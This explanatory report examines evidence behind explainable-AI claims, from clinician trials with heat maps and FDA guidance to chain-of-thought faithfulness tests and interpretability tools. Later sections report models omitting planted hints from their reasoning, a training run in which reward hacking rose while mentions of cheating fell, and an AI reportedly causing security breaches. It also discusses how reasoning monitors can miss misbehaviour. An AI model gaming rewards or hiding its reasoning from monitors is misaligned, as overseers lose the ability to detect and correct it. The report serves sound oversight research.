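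Zest AI also argues that less accurate models harm Black and Hispanic borrowers, and reports that switching to its kind of model has often raised their approval rates by 40% without more defaults. Blattner and Spiess likewise found that the more complex models in their study were generally fairer and more accurate. But Zest AI gives no data for the 40%, and it compares its models with the ones lenders used before. A lender choosing today would need to compare Zest AI's models with the best interpretable model that someone could build from the same records.

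## Whether an explanation helps the person who reads it

A lender owes a refused applicant accurate reasons, whether or not the applicant can act on them. Hospitals, by contrast, buy explanations to help staff make better decisions. A vendor who calls an explanation helpful is therefore making a claim about how it affects people, which no measurement of the model can establish. Testing that claim requires giving the explanation to people like the intended users and seeing what they do with it.

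"Helpful" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence:

- *Feeling informed.* The reader says they understand the output better. A questionnaire can measure this.
- *Trusting the system.* The reader is more willing to follow its advice, which is good only if the advice deserves it.
- *Predicting the system.* The reader can tell what the model will do with a new case. Researchers can test this by hiding the output and asking the reader to guess it.
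- *Catching errors.* The reader follows good advice and rejects bad advice. To test this, researchers need cases where they know the model is wrong.

An explanation can easily make people feel informed and follow a model's advice without helping them understand how the model works or catch its errors. A doctor might read a fluent paragraph about a patient's pneumonia, feel well informed and follow the advice, without realising that the model had relied mostly on the patient's age. For a hospital, catching errors usually matters most, because the doctor is supposed to check the model. The human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act also depend on people being able to catch errors.

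*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name a task it will help people do better and describe how they would use the explanation to do it. A claim that a method "helps clinicians" doesn't name a task or describe how clinicians would use the explanation.

### How many papers test explanations on people

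The best-known figure on this comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US defence department. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, they worked with a librarian to search a large database of research papers and found 18,254 with a term such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. A second search kept only the 253 that also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of these, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people.

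| Papers counted | Number | Share with a human test |
|---|---|---|
| All that matched the explainability terms | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Those that also mentioned tests or feedback from people | 253 | 51% |
| Those that were also on topic | 237 | 54% |

The title uses the figure in the first row, which is right only if none of the 18,001 papers that the second search removed had a human test. Nobody opened those papers to check. The search would have missed an abstract that reported a "user study", a common name for this kind of test, or one that said "we asked forty radiologists". The 18,254 also include papers that use explanations for scientific discovery. Suh and colleagues accept that broad human testing is probably unnecessary for these papers, but they think such papers are a small minority.

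They reply that even if their search was off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. But two of the earlier surveys they cite found a higher share. Nauta and colleagues' review of papers from leading conferences found user tests in about one in five, and a review of 25 papers on explanations for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) found them in eight. A third survey, of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop, found none. One in five is probably the safest figure to quote, with a note that it covers conference papers up to 2020.

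The last row of the table covers papers that mentioned tests or feedback from people in their titles or abstracts. Even so, 46% of them did not test the method with people. Some papers argued that the design was explainable in itself, and others compared the output with labels that people had written earlier.

Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many participants they had, and some had only two or three experts. Suh and colleagues complain that many evaluations only asked people "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", or had them choose between the new method and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. At best, such questions measure whether people feel informed.

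The paper states that for every 1,000 papers that don't explicitly mention humans, fewer than eight provide human evidence. This has no basis, because the team never examined those papers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news article about the work turned the rate into a nonexistent group of "approximately 1,000 papers that never mention humans at all", of which fewer than a dozen had any validation. The article also gives the number of papers with human tests as 126 instead of 128. The statistic is probably a poor basis for criticising vendors' loose claims about explainability.

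In its 2025 report *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed the tests researchers run in papers on recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films or products. CSET found five approaches: case studies, comparisons with other systems, adjusting a system's settings, surveys, and trials in operation. It sorted evaluations into tests of *correctness*, which check whether researchers built the system to their own specifications, and tests of *effectiveness*, which check whether it works as intended in the real world. Researchers strongly favoured tests of correctness.

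CSET chose research papers partly because developers don't always publish their own evaluations, and it warns that the pattern may not hold in other research areas. The distinction is still useful for reading vendor material, because a company could truthfully say "We tested our explanations extensively" without ever having shown one to a customer.

### Heat maps and a biased model

Medicine offers some of the better experiments, because researchers can check a diagnosis against a reference answer. In a trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases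 unaided and six with ratings from an AI model. A random half also saw heat maps (saliency maps) of the areas the model had relied on.

A reasonably accurate model produced the ratings in three of the six cases, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased produced them in the other three. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. That model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well away from the lungs.

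Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from there, in percentage points.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial found no clear protection but can't rule out a modest amount. Clinicians who had the biased model and its heat maps still did about nine points worse than with no AI, a comparison that may matter more to a hospital.

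The heat maps for the age-based model were informative because they showed that a model meant to assess lungs was relying on bones. But being faithful to the model wasn't enough to make the maps useful. To benefit, a clinician had to notice the reliance on bones, recognise what it meant and then discard a confident rating. Jabbour said the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

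The University of Michigan article opens by stating that clinicians can't catch bad AI advice even when they have an explanation. This claim is broader than the result, which is about clinicians' average accuracy in a survey that tested one kind of explanation. The article's picture caption says that "some clinicians" accepted the biased model's false diagnosis of pneumonia, which suggests that others did not.

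A year earlier, Adriel Saporta and colleagues had compared saliency maps from seven methods with human experts on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays, such as lung lesions and enlarged hearts, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. All seven methods did consistently worse than the radiologists, Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*, an article for a radiology news site. The article quotes the team's view that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough" to validate individual clinical decisions.

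No clinicians made decisions with the maps in this comparison, so it can't show whether the maps help them. It also can't show that the maps misdescribe the model because, as Dembinsky and colleagues pointed out, an odd map can come from a bad model as well as a bad explanation. The result is still evidence against a vendor's claim to radiologists that the coloured patch marks the disease.

### Trials since then

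*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) describes an experiment in which 220 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw local explanations, about the case in hand, and others saw global ones. The type of explanation affected how well they diagnosed, but there was no evidence that it affected their confidence or how useful they thought the AI was. A questionnaire about confidence and usefulness would therefore have missed the effect. The physicians also trusted local explanations more than global ones, regardless of whether the advice was correct. A vendor could truthfully report that trust as a benefit, even though it extended to incorrect advice.

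*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for skin cancer. The 76 dermatologists in the study had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of diseased and healthy cases they diagnosed correctly.) The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance. Individual results varied, with 34 dermatologists improving, 22 staying the same and 20 getting worse. The title's claim is fair for the average, but a clinic with three dermatologists couldn't count on an improvement.

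A positive title can also come from a test that any persuasive explanation would pass. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made people more likely to agree with the AI would therefore raise their accuracy, even a false explanation. The paper states this limitation and calls the study a pilot, but the title mentions neither, and a vendor's slide would probably reproduce the title.

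Explanations may do more for people with less expertise. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) tested members of the public on radiology reports, using both correct and incorrect AI predictions. Their answers were more likely to match the expert standard when they had an explanation, after adjusting for factors such as technical literacy and knowledge of the subject. Understanding a report is a different task from making a diagnosis, so vendors shouldn't use evidence about one to promote a product for the other.

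Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) screened 5,687 records for *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the broadest review here, and included 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 192 papers they rejected after full-text review, 90 had not involved health professionals in evaluating the explanations. This is consistent with the complaint of Suh and colleagues and does not depend on their percentage.

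Ud Din and colleagues found that the kind of explanation seems to matter. Several studies linked better decisions and better opinions of the AI to explanations that show similar past cases or use clinical concepts. Attribution methods, which include heat maps, more often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. The reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias. The outcomes they list include understanding, trust, decisions and preference, but they don't mention whether clinicians could predict what the model would do next.

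The newer findings partly match those of Jabbour and colleagues. They give little reason to expect heat maps to protect clinicians from a bad model, but some reason to expect other explanations to improve average accuracy.

### The strongest positive result

Defenders of explanations can point to a large effect among radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups. One group had no help. The other three had advice from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, in different formats:

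- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five likeliest diagnoses, with a short justification for each;
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who got the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a single diagnosis. The 7.2-point difference is the relevant one for explanations because both groups had the AI's answer, but its confidence interval is wide, from 0.3 to 14.2. Radiologists who got a list of five diagnoses were not clearly more accurate than those with no help.

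Part of the 7.2 points may come from better advice rather than from the explanations. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 16 of 20 diagnoses right instead of 15, which could raise the accuracy of radiologists who followed its advice by up to five points. To separate the two effects, Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice and its explanation were correct, and the step-by-step group still did better. They found no significant effect when they kept only the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, though they point out that this removes the cases where the AI's help could matter most.

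The study provides weaker evidence that explanations help radiologists catch errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the single diagnosis. With the list of five, they followed its wrong first choice in 80% of cases. These percentages come from a handful of wrong answers, and the wrong cases differed between formats. Even so, they don't support the abstract's statement that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors". The experiment is good evidence that one format led to more correct diagnoses, but the abstract makes a stronger claim about how that happened.

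Spitzer and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept that needs confirming outside a controlled study. A vendor who used the same format could reasonably cite the work as a reason to run a trial of their own product. The 80% figure is a good reason to run that trial before selling the product, because radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list of alternatives, which looks like the cautious choice.

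### When an explanation keeps software out of device regulation

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as medical devices. Since a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals has been exempt. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, of 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January with a minor correction. Software has to meet four criteria:

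1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

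Products that read X-rays or scans can't meet the first criterion, so a company can't get its chest X-ray software out of device regulation by adding heat maps, however good they are. The University of Michigan article presents its trial as a test of regulators' hopes and mentions the FDA's call for transparency, but the biased X-ray models in the trial could not have qualified for the exemption from device regulation. The trial is relevant only to the general idea that clinicians who can see an explanation will notice a flaw.

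The fourth criterion makes a claim about explanation commercially valuable for software that works from records and guidelines, because a developer whose software meets all four criteria can sell it without the agency's clearance or approval. The law firm Katten advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest "above all" in labelling and interface transparency that support independent clinical judgment.

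To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who and what the software is for, identify its inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the software provide relevant details for each patient, such as any missing data, to help the professional judge its recommendation. Developers can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

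Nearly all of this is disclosure. In the guidance, the FDA says that developers "may need" to test usability in some cases, but it doesn't ask for evidence that clinicians reject wrong recommendations. The FDA does account for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. It treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything.

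The January revision probably made the criterion easier to meet. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on an FDA law blog, that the 2022 version seemed to impose disclosure requirements that were "virtually impossible to meet". The new version accepts a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, and advises against overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, but ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety.

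The revision also changed how many options the software has to show the professional. The 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single answer as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still actively regulate the same software if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

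Asking for disclosure is a reasonable policy for some of these products. In another of the FDA's examples, software suggests treatments for kidney failure by matching the patient's records to a clinical guideline. It names the guideline, shows how the patient meets its criteria and flags missing data. A doctor can check the suggestion against the guideline, which is much easier than working out what a yellow patch over a collarbone means, so the disappointing results for heat maps may not apply to this kind of software.

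The guidance also includes an example that fails, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram based on the patient's records and the radiologist's report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling describes its purpose, users and outputs. The FDA still counts it as a device because the developer hasn't adequately disclosed the inputs or given enough detail about the data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply more widely, and because the doctor can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendation.

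Suppose the developer fixes all three problems, using SHAP values to list the key variables, and then writes in a brochure, "Clinicians can see which factors influenced each recommendation." The buyer can check that by looking at the screen, provided someone has tested whether the values describe the model. If the next brochure reads "Clinicians can verify each recommendation and catch mistakes", the claim is now about what clinicians can do rather than what the software displays. The exemption is no evidence for that claim, because the FDA hasn't had to clear or approve exempt software.

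An imaging vendor who writes that "heat maps help radiologists verify the AI's findings" has a similar problem, and the published trials make it harder to solve. To support the claim, the vendor needs to test its own product on cases that include wrong findings. It could then give hospitals a claim they could check, such as (with invented numbers) "In a study of 60 radiologists, those who saw our explanations rejected 70% of the AI's false findings, compared with 55% of those who saw the findings alone."

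## Reasoning text and model internals offered as explanations of language models

The language model that suggested diagnoses to radiologists also wrote the step-by-step text that helped them diagnose scans. A hospital could easily take such text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Companies also offer explanations based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Both kinds of explanation are backed by research, but vendors often describe them in stronger terms than the researchers did.

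### Testing reasoning text with planted hints

Practitioners often assume that a model's step-by-step explanation reveals what influenced its answer, according to Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, which tested the assumption on more than 9,000 cases. Researchers do this by planting an influence of their own:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
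3. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning text in those cases mentions the hint.

The result, usually called a faithfulness rate, is the share of the changed answers whose text mentions the hint. If hints change a model's answer 10 times and its text mentions the hint in 9 of those cases, it scores 90%. A model that changes its answer 500 times and mentions the hint in 450 gets the same score, so a buyer can't tell from the rate how easily hints sway the model.

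The best-known test is by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. The texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the amount of detail in an explanation does not show whether it is complete.

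Both models are now nearly two years old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 newer and older open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint.

The table includes another test, by Chua and Evans, that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, cite alongside Anthropic's figures.

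| Test | Model | Changed answers whose text mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% |
| Young, lowest result | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young, highest result | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice, with rates 20 points apart. This may be partly because the rates depend on a judgment, usually made by another language model, about whether a text acknowledges the hint. Young reports that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, some of the judging methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

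How open models are about using a hint also depends on the kind of hint. The models Young tested were least open about hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) and to someone's opinion (53.9%). Young had expected them to be least open about hints hidden in a file's data or in the code that marks the answers. Young also cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A vendor who tested only one kind of hint could therefore report almost any rate, depending on the kind chosen.

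The text a customer sees may be even less informative. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and "systematically suppress" it. A simpler explanation is that the answers are shorter and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, a business whose software displays only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning, can't rely on a rate measured on the full reasoning text.

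### What an omitted hint proves

A text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. Suppose a model works through a chemistry question, narrows it down to two options and picks the one the professor prefers. The chemistry in its text may have influenced the answer even though the text doesn't mention the professor. The omission hardly matters to a student checking the chemistry. But if a model is deciding whether to shortlist a job applicant and its text omits the influence of the applicant's sex, that influence matters more than everything in the text.

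*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) provides further evidence by looking for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary prompts, without planted hints. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a different line of reasoning each time. The study found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

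Barez and colleagues collect several other kinds of evidence. In one case, a model calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. In another, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a text about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. They conclude that a model can do much of its work by several routes in parallel, while its text presents a single sequence.

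They also counted how often researchers assume otherwise. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 in medical AI and 17 of 27 in autonomous systems. The abstract says that papers in high-stakes fields, including law, rely heavily on this claim, but only one of the four law papers did so.

The title *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* is also stronger than the paper's advice, which is to keep using reasoning text for communication but not to treat it as sufficient without further checks. Part of the difference comes from an unusually strict definition of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues call a text faithful only if it reflects the model's decision process and the reasoning is correct. By that standard, an accurate report of a model's faulty reason for rejecting a job applicant would be unfaithful, even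 though an auditor would want that report.

The argument that a good explanation of a right answer is valuable, however the model reached it, is convincing where the reader can check the answer from the text alone. For example, anyone can verify that a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm. A doctor can similarly compare a diagnosis with textbook reasoning, but can't tell from the text whether the model would have given a different diagnosis if the patient were of a different race.

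### How training can change the text

Reasoning text can also become less informative during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its results. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

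The run concerned *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on the task. Over the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning text rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the text for such words would have reported a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

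In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of talk about cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the text probably caused the change. The result comes from one small run, so it can't show how much an ordinary commercial model leaves out. It does give buyers a reason to ask a developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning.

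### From "imperfect" monitoring to a safeguard

Korbak and colleagues (2025), researchers from several competing AI companies and universities, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text is still worth reading. They argue that models which reason at length do more of the relevant computation in natural language, where people or other software can look for signs of misbehaviour. They want developers to monitor this text alongside other safety measures, but say that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and that changes in training could destroy its value.

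The claim that reasoning text is useful for monitoring a model is more modest than the claim that it explains each answer, because monitoring can detect a problem without identifying its cause. The argument for monitoring is strongest for long, difficult tasks, in which a model may need to write down its plan to carry it out. A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it, so low scores on tests of whether models mention such hints don't refute the case for monitoring.

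The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI developers, repeats the argument in an issue brief for policy readers. The brief's conclusion keeps the most important qualification, that this window into a model's reasoning is "fragile". But it also describes monitoring as a tool for "ensuring that AI systems behave as intended", which a method that misses some misbehaviour can't do. The brief sensibly asks for research and for standards to measure how well monitoring works.

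An article by FirstPrinciples goes further and describes a shift "from output monitoring to process monitoring", which changes the subject of the claim from the reasoning text to the process behind it. The model produces the reasoning text, so a monitor that reads it is still reading output, and the hint tests cast doubt on whether the text matches the process. The article also stresses how many famous researchers put their names to the paper, which is a good reason to read it but adds no evidence.

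In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One of the four things they will assess is whether reasoning about subverting the company's controls "would be detectable", so that question was still open. A vendor that already promises its monitor will catch a model planning something harmful should be able to show that it has run the kind of tests OpenAI and Apollo Research think they still need to run.

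### A log of actions and an account of reasons

Business software often puts two very different things under a heading such as "audit trail" or "reasoning trace". Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, to process claims. The trail for one claim might read:

- 14:02: opened the claim file
- 14:03: retrieved section 4 of the policy
- 14:03: "The damage predates the policy, so the claim isn't covered."
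- 14:04: sent a refusal letter

Ordinary software recorded the first, second and fourth lines, and the insurer can check them against its own systems. The model wrote the third line. The insurer can check whether the damage predates the policy, but can't confirm from the log that this was why the model refused the claim. Similarly, a citation in a legal research tool identifies a document but doesn't show what the model did with it.

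In 2025, Amazon's documentation for its Bedrock agents said that a trace would help developers follow the agent's reasoning process. The trace listed the tools the agent had called and the documents it had retrieved, along with a written rationale. The lists are good evidence of what happened, but the claim that the rationale shows the agent's reasoning process needs the kind of test described above.

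In the product menu of *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit lab Transluce invites customers to "Analyze and understand AI agent behavior" with its tool Docent. This claim is limited to behavior, which people can study from records of what an agent did. A reseller who changed it to "understand AI agent decisions" would need evidence about what caused that behavior.

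A good log may be all a business needs. In *AI actionability over interpretability*, Hsu argues that people should stop trying to interpret these models and instead set up their use so that someone can correct mistakes. Hsu sees promise in tracing agents' actions and in chain of thought. The insurer could use its log to find every claim in which the agent opened the wrong policy. But it would have to rerun claims with the postcode changed to find out whether the agent treats some postcodes more harshly, and the rationales would help little.

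Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's advice to businesses, compares explaining a language model to explaining an illness. "I was run down and caught something at a party" is good enough for most purposes, although a full explanation would involve countless cells and viruses. The comparison is helpful, but the simple answer is useful only if it's true, and people can also be wrong about where they caught an illness.

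Debevoise overstates the difficulty when it says that the outputs are probabilistic and "therefore defy step by step tracing". Chance enters when the software picks each word from the model's list of likely next words. An engineer can usually turn off this random choice, as Young did to make the tests repeatable, and record all the arithmetic that comes before it. Making sense of the billions of recorded numbers is the hard part. US bank supervisors have left this problem to the banks, since their guidance on models excludes generative AI.

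### How a sparse autoencoder works

Making sense of those numbers is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. At each word, a layer of a language model holds its current activity as a list of several thousand numbers. A single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognise, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that tries to separate them. If x is the list of numbers, then

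f = ReLU(Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Df + c

The first formula turns x into f, a much longer list with one entry for each feature. ReLU changes negative entries to zero. The second formula uses f to rebuild the original list as closely as possible, giving x̂. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to keep this quantity small over a large amount of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, which pushes most entries to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then look at the passages where a feature is most active and name the feature, often with another language model's help.

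The features depend partly on the autoencoder used to find them, as an invented example shows. Suppose the language model's activity is just two numbers, (3, 4). An autoencoder with a feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it exactly by setting that feature to 5. Another autoencoder for the same model might have only the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and can also rebuild it exactly, by setting them to 3 and 4. Researchers might name the single feature "French contract law" and the other two "French" and "contract law". The penalty is lower for the first description (5λ against 7λ), but an autoencoder can use that description only if it has the single feature.

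### From features to attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. For that, researchers at Anthropic developed *attribution graphs*, diagrams of how features combine to produce one particular output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Building one takes five steps:

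1. Train a stand-in for part of the model, made of features like those of a sparse autoencoder.
2. Run one prompt through it, and add corrections wherever its activity differs from the real model's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer.
4. Remove the weak connections, then group and name the features that remain.
5. Suppress or strengthen some of those features in the real model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

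The fifth step makes this much better evidence than a plausible picture. In one example, the model added 36 and 59. The graph had one route that estimated the sum and another that calculated its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers prompted the model to explain its answer, its output described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

Barez and colleagues use this case as evidence that chain of thought omits a model's shortcuts. But the model wrote that description in reply to a question asked after it had answered, so it wasn't a chain of thought in the usual sense. The case is good evidence against asking a chatbot to explain an answer it has already given, which is probably what most customers do.

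Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples in the paper are the successful ones. Even in those, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The corrections in the second step stand for computation that nobody has explained. The method also takes the model's *attention* patterns as given. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one word to another, so a graph can't explain why the model drew on one word rather than another.

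*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers built on the autoencoder's features did worse than a *linear probe*, a simple weighted sum of the model's raw activity, especially on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others.

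This result comes from one task at one company, and sparse autoencoders may have the least to offer in detecting a known problem. A probe can detect only what someone has already thought to look for, while a list of features might reveal something unexpected. The result is still awkward for a vendor that sells feature-based monitoring as the most advanced option, because a cheaper method that offers no explanation may catch more.

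### From the research paper to the AI Action Plan

The attribution graph work makes it possible to compare the wording in four kinds of document from 2025.

| Document | How it describes the state of knowledge |
|---|---|
| Research paper | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried |
| Anthropic's announcement | "Tracing the thoughts of a large language model" |
| *MIT Technology Review* headline | Anthropic "can now track the bizarre inner workings" of a model |
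| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" |

The announcement's title calls features "thoughts" and omits that the method didn't give satisfying insight for three-quarters of prompts. The text is more careful, and states that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts and that people need hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Readers who got that far would not be misled, but a headline writer has little room for these limitations.

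The Action Plan, the US government's AI strategy, states that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and calls for research to change that. The policy text is therefore an exception to the pattern of claims growing stronger as they move away from research. Officials had a reason to describe the problem as unsolved, because they were proposing to fund work on it. The plan doesn't cite the attribution graphs, so we can't tell from it what officials thought of them.

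Later commercial and press writing inflates claims more clearly. Method (2026), a consultancy, writes that a model's residual stream "contains everything the model knows and believes" at each step, though it had put "knows" in quotation marks two sentences earlier. The *residual stream* is the running list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to, and it is the same activity that a sparse autoencoder takes apart. Most of what a model has learned is in the numbers fixed by training, and only a little of that affects the stream for any given word.

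The Information's headline *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* refers to Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. The headline presents decoding as something Goodfire already does, but the summary on the same page describes the technology only as one that "aims to figure out" why models behave as they do.

### Goodfire at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to The Information, OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, which is backed by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

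On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. According to the page's summary, all four will "independently evaluate" its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the fuller description, in which Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs by analysing the model's internals. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on.

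This is valuable work, but "independently evaluate" is a strong term for it. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. Helping a developer find bugs in its training is closer to consulting. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but writes that it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

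Among the other assessors, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests and will report to both the public and the company. Apollo Research will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If a vendor later writes that "independent experts have examined our model's internals", the buyer should ask whether those experts were free to publish a bad result.

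### Whether these methods support real decisions

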